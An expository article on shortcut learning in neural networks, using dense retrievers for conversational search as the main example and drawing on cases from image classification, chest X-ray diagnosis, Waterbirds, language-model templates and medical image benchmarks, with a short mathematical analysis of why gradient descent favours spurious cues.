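# Shortcut learning in neural networks, with dense retrieval as the worked case

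## Shortcuts, distribution shift and how a dense retriever is trained

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network gets its answers right in training by using a cue that stops working once the data change. Researchers have found it in image classifiers, medical models and language systems, and search engines are prone to it too. In conversational search, a user asks several questions in a row, and the system must find a passage that answers the latest one, using the earlier turns as context. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, describe a conversation in which the user asked about winning the World Cup after earlier answers had mentioned Russia and the World Cup. The system returned passages that matched those terms but did not answer the question.

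Training rewarded this behaviour because, while a conversation stays on one subject, the passage that answers the next question usually resembles the last few answers. A system that matches the earlier turns and makes little use of the new question therefore does well on most of its training examples. The error shows only when the new question changes the subject.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Later work builds on this definition. A decision rule is the mapping from input to output that a network has after training. The intended cue is the property that the rule should use, which in search is whether a passage answers the query. A spurious cue is a property that correlates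 with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, such as a passage's similarity to the earlier turns of the conversation. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later, such as when real users change the subject more often than the people in the training conversations did.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the definition with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. Nothing in the training pictures favored shape, since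 position separated the two classes equally well. The number of white pixels would also have separated them, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they carry:

| Decision rule | Example with stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
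| Overfitting | Memory of individual training pictures | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Position of the object | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | Shape of the object | works | works | works |

The middle two rows are easy to confuse. Developers usually check a model by splitting the available data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This catches overfitting, because memorising one picture doesn't help with a new one, but it can't catch a shortcut, because a random split puts the spurious cue in both parts. If a developer holds out a tenth of a set of conversations, those conversations will stay on topic as much as the rest, so a retriever that matches the earlier turns will pass. Exposing a shortcut requires test data in which the spurious cue doesn't predict the right answer.

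Testing a model on different data does not always reveal a shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a mathematical model with one stable feature and one shortcut feature. In its noisy version, training settles on the shortcut rule once the shortcut feature's average correlation in the training groups exceeds a threshold γ. That rule then fails on a new group only if the correlation there is below γ, and does worse than guessing only if the correlation is negative. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut without failing on new data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found a similar problem in the datasets that researchers use to test how well question-answering models generalise. The datasets differed vastly in how well they revealed shortcuts, and the training and test datasets largely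 shared the same ones. A good score on a second dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids a suspected shortcut, unless someone has checked that the shortcut feature behaves differently there.

There have been several attempts to put all this in mathematical form. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, with $y$ as the right answer, and require

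$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

In the toy example, a star's shape stays the same between training and test, but its position changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a different definition, under which a spurious feature must add information about $y$ beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. The two definitions give different results for the stars and moons. Shape alone determines the label, so position adds no information once the shape is known and is not spurious under the second definition, even though the network relied on it. The second definition suits tasks in which the intended cue is noisy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal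 definition. The behavioural definition from Geirhos and colleagues is enough for diagnostic work.

It is harder to tell a spurious cue from a useful one. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but that definition is too strict for building models. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, and moonlight has no effect on the tide, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well because the link is stable. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. The reasons given for objecting to a correlation were that it was irrelevant to the task, it did not generalise, a person would not use it, or using it did harm. These reasons can conflict, so someone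 has to choose between them.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of the background in a bird photograph, which is a spurious cue for classifying the bird by its own features but the intended cue for classifying it by habitat. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend time on water) from those that data collection creates, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Both kinds can lead to shortcuts, but the first kind often still holds after deployment, so a model that uses it may keep working for a long time.

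Conversational search has this ambiguity built in. In one conversation that Kim and Kim print, about the James Bond film *A View to a Kill*, the fifth question asks in how many films "the actor" played "the character". Only the earlier turns show that this means Roger Moore and Bond. Those turns are a legitimate part of the query, and a retriever needs them to interpret such questions. A rule that uses them in place of the latest question is a shortcut.

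### What a dense retriever computes

Kim and Kim's system is a dense retriever, a search model that turns the query and each document into a vector (a list of numbers) and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Its design comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). The model in that paper, usually called DPR, became a standard starting point.

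1. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each and put the article's title in front of every passage.
2. One neural network, the passage encoder $E_P$, turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. This happens once, before anyone has asked anything.
3. When a question arrives, a second network, the question encoder $E_Q$, turns it into a vector of the same length. Both encoders start out as copies of BERT, a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text.
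4. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results.

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

5. The system returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, typically 20 to 100 of them.

Some retrievers use the cosine instead, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. Step 5 is nearest-neighbour search. Comparing the question with all 21 million vectors would be slow, so Karpukhin and colleagues used FAISS, an open-source library that arranges the vectors in an index and finds the best matches quickly. Their server handled 995 questions a second. Encoding the passages beforehand took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours. Anyone who retrains the passage encoder to remove a shortcut has to encode the whole collection again before testing the result.

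The two encoders process their inputs separately. A network that read the question and the passage together could compare them word by word, and Karpukhin and colleagues use one in a later stage to choose among the passages already retrieved. It would be far too slow for the whole collection, because each score depends on both the question and the passage, so none can be computed in advance. Separate encoders are faster, but they have to fit everything about a passage into one vector before the question is known, and everything about a conversation into one vector too. The final score is a single number that does not show which words in the query produced it, so finding a shortcut in a dense retriever takes deliberate tests.

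BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, is much easier to inspect. It has no learned vectors. For each query word $t$ that occurs in a document, it adds

$$\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf}$$

to the document's score. Here $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and $\text{idf}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for words few documents contain. The ratio $dl/avdl$ compares the document's length with the average, so that long documents do not win just by having more words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are settings for the user to choose. Repetition brings diminishing returns: with $k_1 = 1$ and a document of average length, one occurrence earns half of a word's maximum contribution, two earn two thirds, and ten earn about nine tenths.

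BM25 struggles when a relevant passage uses different words from the question. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword system can't match "bad guy" to "villain", but a dense retriever can represent them with similar vectors. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of the test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, BM25 did better, with 68.8% compared with 63.2% for DPR. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words, and because the passages came from only about 500 articles, which made the training examples very lopsided.

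BM25 cannot learn a shortcut from labelled examples because it is not trained on any. A shortcut that a dataset's makers have left in can still raise its score, and this probably explains part of the SQuAD result. BM25 is a useful baseline because it only matches words, so if it does very well on a task that is supposed to require understanding, the task may be easier than it looks.

### The contrastive loss and its negatives

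Before training, the two encoders have no particular reason to put a question near its answer. Training supplies one through a loss, a number that is large when the scores are bad and that the training procedure lowers step by step. Dense retrievers generally use a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, write it as

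$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in S}\exp(\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

where $p^+$ is the right passage (the positive) and $S$ contains $p^+$ together with a set of wrong passages (the negatives). The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right passage when it has to pick one from $S$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in score counts; DPR's loss has the same form with $\tau = 1$.

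Suppose the right passage scores 0.8, one wrong passage scores 0.7 and another scores 0.3, with $\tau = 0.1$. The right passage has a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.32. Without the passage that scored 0.7, the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01, so nearly all of the loss came from the wrong passage that scored almost as high as the right one. If every negative is easy, the loss is close to zero and the model has little left to learn from.

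The formula does not specify where the negatives come from. A collection has millions of passages that do not answer a given question, and encoding even a few hundred of them for every question would take a lot of compute. In-batch negatives avoid most of this computation by reusing passages. In a batch of, say, 128 questions, each with its right passage, the right passages of the other 127 questions serve as the wrong passages for each question. Karpukhin and colleagues stack the question vectors into a matrix $Q$ and the passage vectors into a matrix $P$, so the product $QP^{\top}$ holds the score of every question with every passage in the batch. The 128 entries on the diagonal are the scores of the right pairs, and the other 16,256 are the scores of wrong pairs. The passage encoder processes only 128 passages, whereas giving every question its own 127 negatives would mean processing 16,384.

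The trick predates DPR, and *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) traces it to Smart Reply, a system that suggests replies to messages. Because the trick ties the number of negatives to the batch size, *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) warns that a small batch may not offer enough variety. But in a large batch, or in a narrow subject area, another question's passage is likely to be relevant to this question too, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes. Such a passage is called a false negative because training treats it as irrelevant.

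In-batch negatives are mostly easy, because a passage that answers another question is usually about something else. A hard negative is a wrong passage chosen because it looks relevant. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to find passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer. They added one per question and also used it as a negative for every other question in the batch, so a batch of 128 gave each question 127 in-batch negatives and 128 more from BM25. Another system, ANCE, finds hard negatives with the retriever being trained. At intervals during training, the current model searches the collection, and its highest-ranked wrong passages become the next negatives. These passages are hard for that particular model, but repeatedly indexing and searching the collection takes a lot of computing.

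Hard negatives also bring in more false negatives, because the passages that look most relevant often are relevant but unlabelled. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from the paper on RocketQA, a later retriever, that 70% of top-ranked unlabelled passages were correct answers. Current models tend to use both kinds of negative at different stages. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) starts with in-batch negatives and masks the false ones it detects. It then turns off in-batch negatives for fine-tuning, where each query comes with an explicit group of eight candidates. The kind of negative also affects which cues a retriever learns, and Kim and Kim suspected that easy in-batch negatives encouraged the shortcut in their own system.

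### Measuring retrieval

Suppose the collection holds two relevant passages for a query, and the retriever returns five passages with the relevant ones in second and fifth place. These are the common metrics and their values for this list:

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@k | Share of the query's relevant passages that appear in the top k | Recall@3 = 0.5; Recall@5 = 1 |
| MRR (mean reciprocal rank) | One divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries | 1/2 = 0.5 for this query |
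| nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | Sum of 1/log₂(rank + 1) over the relevant passages in the top k, divided by the same sum for the best possible order | nDCG@5 = (0.63 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.62 |

When annotators have graded passages by relevance, nDCG gives more weight to the more relevant ones. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes nDCG@10 as the standard metric on BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval tests. MRR often has a cutoff too. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), a query scores zero under MRR@k if nothing relevant appears in the top k. DPR's "top-k accuracy" is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. It matches Recall@k only when each question has a single relevant passage.

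All of these are averages, which can hide a shortcut. On MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries, Wischounig and colleagues report an MRR@10 of 0.261 with in-batch negatives, 0.299 with hard negatives from BM25 and 0.330 with ANCE. A value of 0.33 could mean that the first relevant passage is usually in third place, or that a third of the queries have a relevant passage at the top and the rest have none in the first ten. The difference matters when looking for a shortcut, because the failures may all fall on queries where the spurious cue favors an irrelevant passage.

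The labels also need checking. Kim and Kim present the Bond conversation as a case in which the retriever without hard negatives failed by following the previous answer. The passage it returned was not the labelled one, but it says that Moore made seven appearances as 007, which is what the user wanted to know. The retriever may well have found this passage by a shortcut, but a metric that counted it as useless would still be wrong.

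Someone who suspects a shortcut should therefore name a particular cue and build a test in which following that cue gives the wrong answer. If the test confirms the suspicion, they should find and change whatever in the training data, the negatives or the loss made the cue useful during training. Running the same test on the retrained model shows whether the change worked, and an ordinary benchmark shows any loss in overall performance.

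## Shortcuts found in images, medicine and language

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports an influential test that set shape against texture in image classification. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, tended to rely on texture after training on the large photo collection ImageNet, although many researchers had assumed that they recognised objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, although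 it had classified the unaltered pictures correctly.

Networks needed little information about shape to do well on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photos. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. By the same top-five measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on the original photos and 16.4% on the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photos classified by shape in 81% of the conflict cases. It scored 82.6% on ordinary photos, about ten points below the usual model, but training on both collections and then fine-tuning on the originals closed that gap.

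Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that the elephant skin brought color and pieces of outline with it, and that it also covered the background, which gave texture more of the picture. The human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

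| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (smoothing that keeps edges) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Overall shape (picture cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 pieces, shuffled) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Color (conversion to grey) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. The table still shows some reliance on texture, since the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without it, while people lost about 2%. The removal methods are also imperfect, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds edges that no natural photo has.

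A conflict test shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, while a removal test shows how much its performance depends on one cue. A model can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still perform fairly well without texture. Anyone testing a retriever has to decide which of these to measure.

### Hospital signals in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, networks have used traces of where an image was taken, which, unlike texture, are not a property of the object shown. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above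 a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

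A network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

Within one hospital, the hospital signal is the same for every patient, so it can't help to rank them. There, the network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for networks trained on each hospital alone. Combining the data therefore brought almost no improvement in telling sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital.

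To test the cause directly, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a stronger spurious cue for pneumonia, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

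The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates may also come from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted cases in which a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Although the combined network from the main experiment relied on the hospital, it scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on single hospitals (0.725 and 0.756), but its 0.931 was still a poor guide to its performance at a new hospital.

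A network trained on data from a single hospital could also have learned a shortcut. A network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with perfect accuracy, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

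*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists similar cases from earlier work. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, another recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and models have detected cancer from a laboratory's staining patterns.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

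Zech and colleagues could test their model on a third hospital. Without such a hospital, a tester who suspects a particular cue can split the available test data by that cue and score each part separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

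A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. This example shows how both can be true:

| Group | Share of training pictures | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99% | 72.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 98% | 21.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 72% | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 60% | 0.7 |
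| All | 100% | | 97.3 |

The average and the 60% match the published results, and the other three accuracies are invented to fit them. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so a model with the table's other three accuracies could get all of them wrong and still average 96.6%. If half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, the model in the table would score 84%.

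Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the real model classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. Average accuracy can also be a bad way to choose between models. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy while their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

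Dharmasiri and colleagues identify the groups at risk with a ratio. For a class $y$ and a cue $a$,

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

compares how often the cue occurs within the class with how often it occurs overall. About 74% of all the Waterbirds backgrounds are land but only 5% of the waterbirds' backgrounds are, which gives a ratio of 0.07. A value below 1 marks a group for which the cue tends to point to the wrong answer. In conversational search, the equivalent group would be questions that change the subject, and a tester could report recall for those questions separately.

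This method requires someone to have thought of the cue and labelled it, and each group needs enough examples. Sagawa and colleagues made their own pictures, so they could balance the backgrounds in their validation and test data. Delzer and Bender left their validation data imbalanced, as people with scarce data often must, and found that it had too few examples from the rare groups to choose between models reliably. Group labels can also guide retraining.

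### Sentence patterns in language models

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in text. The MultiNLI dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" often appear in the contradictions. A fine-tuned BERT reached 82.5% accuracy on average but 65.7% on the worst group of examples. Other researchers had already shown that models could often answer such questions from the second sentence alone, and that words shared by the two sentences could mislead them.

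In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked at whether larger language models use a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a prompt. They use the term "syntactic template" for a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If geography questions usually follow one template, a model may learn to associate that template with geography and rely less on what the words mean.

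They fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template. The wording was neutral and said only that two things were associated. The models then had to complete sentences that used either the usual template for that type of fact or the template for another type. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

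| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Another type's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same grammatical pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the template cut accuracy by more than half, and the smaller models showed large drops too. With the usual template, antonyms did as well as synonyms, even though they should change the meaning. Random words with the same grammar mostly failed, so the pattern alone was not enough. The paper's opening example, in which a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment. Giving each type of fact a single template also creates a much stronger link between the two than ordinary text would. The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut,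 but it is weak evidence of how often models learn it in normal training.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training instructions with fixed templates. When the models judged the sentiment of tweets and the prompts used synonyms, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 0.33.

These drops are harder to interpret. A template counted as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A near-copy of a prompt that failed will often fail too, so the definition itself creates some of the gap. Of these models, only OLMo 2 was known to have trained on the data, so Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

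### Answering questions about missing images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six image-and-text models on the picture quizzes from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

A model that answers correctly without the picture hasn't necessarily used a shortcut, because the written case may contain enough information for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the picture and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the picture because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the right response.

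Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were missing. This measure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 60% with images would keep 42% of that score by guessing at random.

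In their other experiment, they took a small language model that can't process images and fine-tuned it on the text of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. It beat every multimodal model they compared it with on the held-out test questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have picked up regularities in how the questions and answers were written.

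When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when they left the image out without comment. A test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how much a model gets from the text.

Benchmarks differ in how they let models answer visual questions without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on the text of some test questions and testing it on the rest without images. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this training raised a model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. On MMMU, which demands more subject knowledge, the training helped little, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. General knowledge probably explains more of that score than patterns in the benchmark do.

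The answer options can matter as much as the question. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in their 175 questions with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy with the picture rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected from an easier test. Without the picture, it fell from 37.7% to 20%, the level of chance. Its above-chance score without the picture had depended on the original options, which it may have seen in training because the quizzes are public. Shuffling the original options lowered the score without the picture to 32%, a difference of only ten questions.

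Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured what each part of the input contributes, using 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. These are the averages for a panel of 13 open-model configurations:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues edited the answer options to find out which cues the models were using, but kept the image, the question and the correct answer. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening this out lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. In 101 questions, only the correct option mentioned location or direction, and removing that difference lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. In another 101, rewriting implausible wrong options, such as those with "always" or "never",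 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

An edit can also make a question harder for unrelated reasons, so Wang and colleagues checked which wrong options the models chose. After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This supports the idea that the models used length as a cue, although the edits may also have made the edited options more plausible.

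Erasing arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images only slightly reduced the accuracy of some models that had often mentioned the marks in their explanations, while one version of Qwen3.5 lost 3.8 points. A model's explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it depends on a cue.

Finally, Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired the questions to make a set of 1,000 with fewer shortcuts. On this set, accuracy was 26.6% with the full input and 5.2% without the image. But random guessing scores 20% on one of the three source datasets, so the 5.2% suggests that the filter favored questions whose text misleads these models, and doesn't show that the text is uninformative.

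### Recurring cues and when they are legitimate

Five types of cue come up repeatedly in these cases, and each has a possible equivalent in search:

| Type of cue | Cases | What to check in a retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Water behind a bird, snow behind a wolf | Earlier turns of a conversation that match a passage |
| Source of the data | Hospital, copyright tag, laboratory stain | The dataset or website a passage comes from |
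| Surface form | Texture, sentence template, "always" and "never" | Shared words and writing style |
| Length | Longest option is correct | Length of the passage |
| Position | Corner of the picture, order of the options | Where in the passage the answer appears |

But some of these cues are useful. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depended more on texture than other networks did, and that networks for medical images depended more on color. Both make sense, because farmland looks like a texture from above and color matters in diagnosing skin and tissue. Even the hospital in the X-ray study was informative, since patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have pneumonia.

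To be acceptable, a cue must help with the decision people need to make, as well as have a stable link to the right answer. Zech and colleagues give the example of X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, which often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that relied on the tube might work in every hospital, so testing it at a new one might not reveal the problem. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients who had not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

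Whether marks on an image are a shortcut also depends on the task, as it did for the background of a bird photograph. Wang and colleagues note that marks may help when a model assists someone who has already marked the area of interest, but that they give the answer away in a benchmark that tests whether the model can find that area by itself.

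## Why training settles on the easier cue

In the stars and moons experiment, the network learned position although shape would have worked just as well on the training pictures. The data alone can't explain this, so part of the cause must be gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A model with two weights is enough to show how this can favor a spurious cue.

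### A model with two weights

Suppose every example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. The intended feature equals $y$ and the spurious feature equals $5y$, so they carry the same information on different scales. Logistic regression adds up the weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2).$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence.

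If the cue holds in every training example, then $m = w_1 + 5w_2$. Raising $w_2$ increases the margin five times as much as raising $w_1$, so gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the ratio 1:5. The weights never stop growing, because a larger margin always lowers this loss a little further, but their ratio settles. Whenever a linear model can separate the classes, the ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here that solution is

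$$(w_1, w_2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{26}, \tfrac{5}{26}\right).$$

The cue supplies 5 × 5/26 = 25/26 of the margin, and the intended feature supplies 1/26. If the cue reverses, the margin becomes 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26 and the model gives the wrong answer, although the intended feature is still correct.

Suppose the cue points the wrong way in 5% of the training examples. At the start all examples have equal influence, so the first step changes the intended feature's weight in proportion to 1 and the cue's weight in proportion to 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 4.5. The cue then contributes 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 times as much to the score as the intended feature, so the model misclassifies all of that 5%.

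Further training corrects this, but slowly. The exceptions add the requirement that $w_1 - 5w_2 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both requirements are (1, 0), which give the cue no weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model classifies the other 95% of examples correctly after one step but needs more than 200 steps to get the exceptions right.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-weight model has to use the intended feature because nothing else can explain the exceptions. Real inputs contain many irrelevant details that a model can use to memorise individual examples.

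Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same linear problem with 298 random noise features added. The cue was ten times as large as the intended feature and held in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On new data where the cue held only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of new examples that followed the cue and about 30% of those that didn't.

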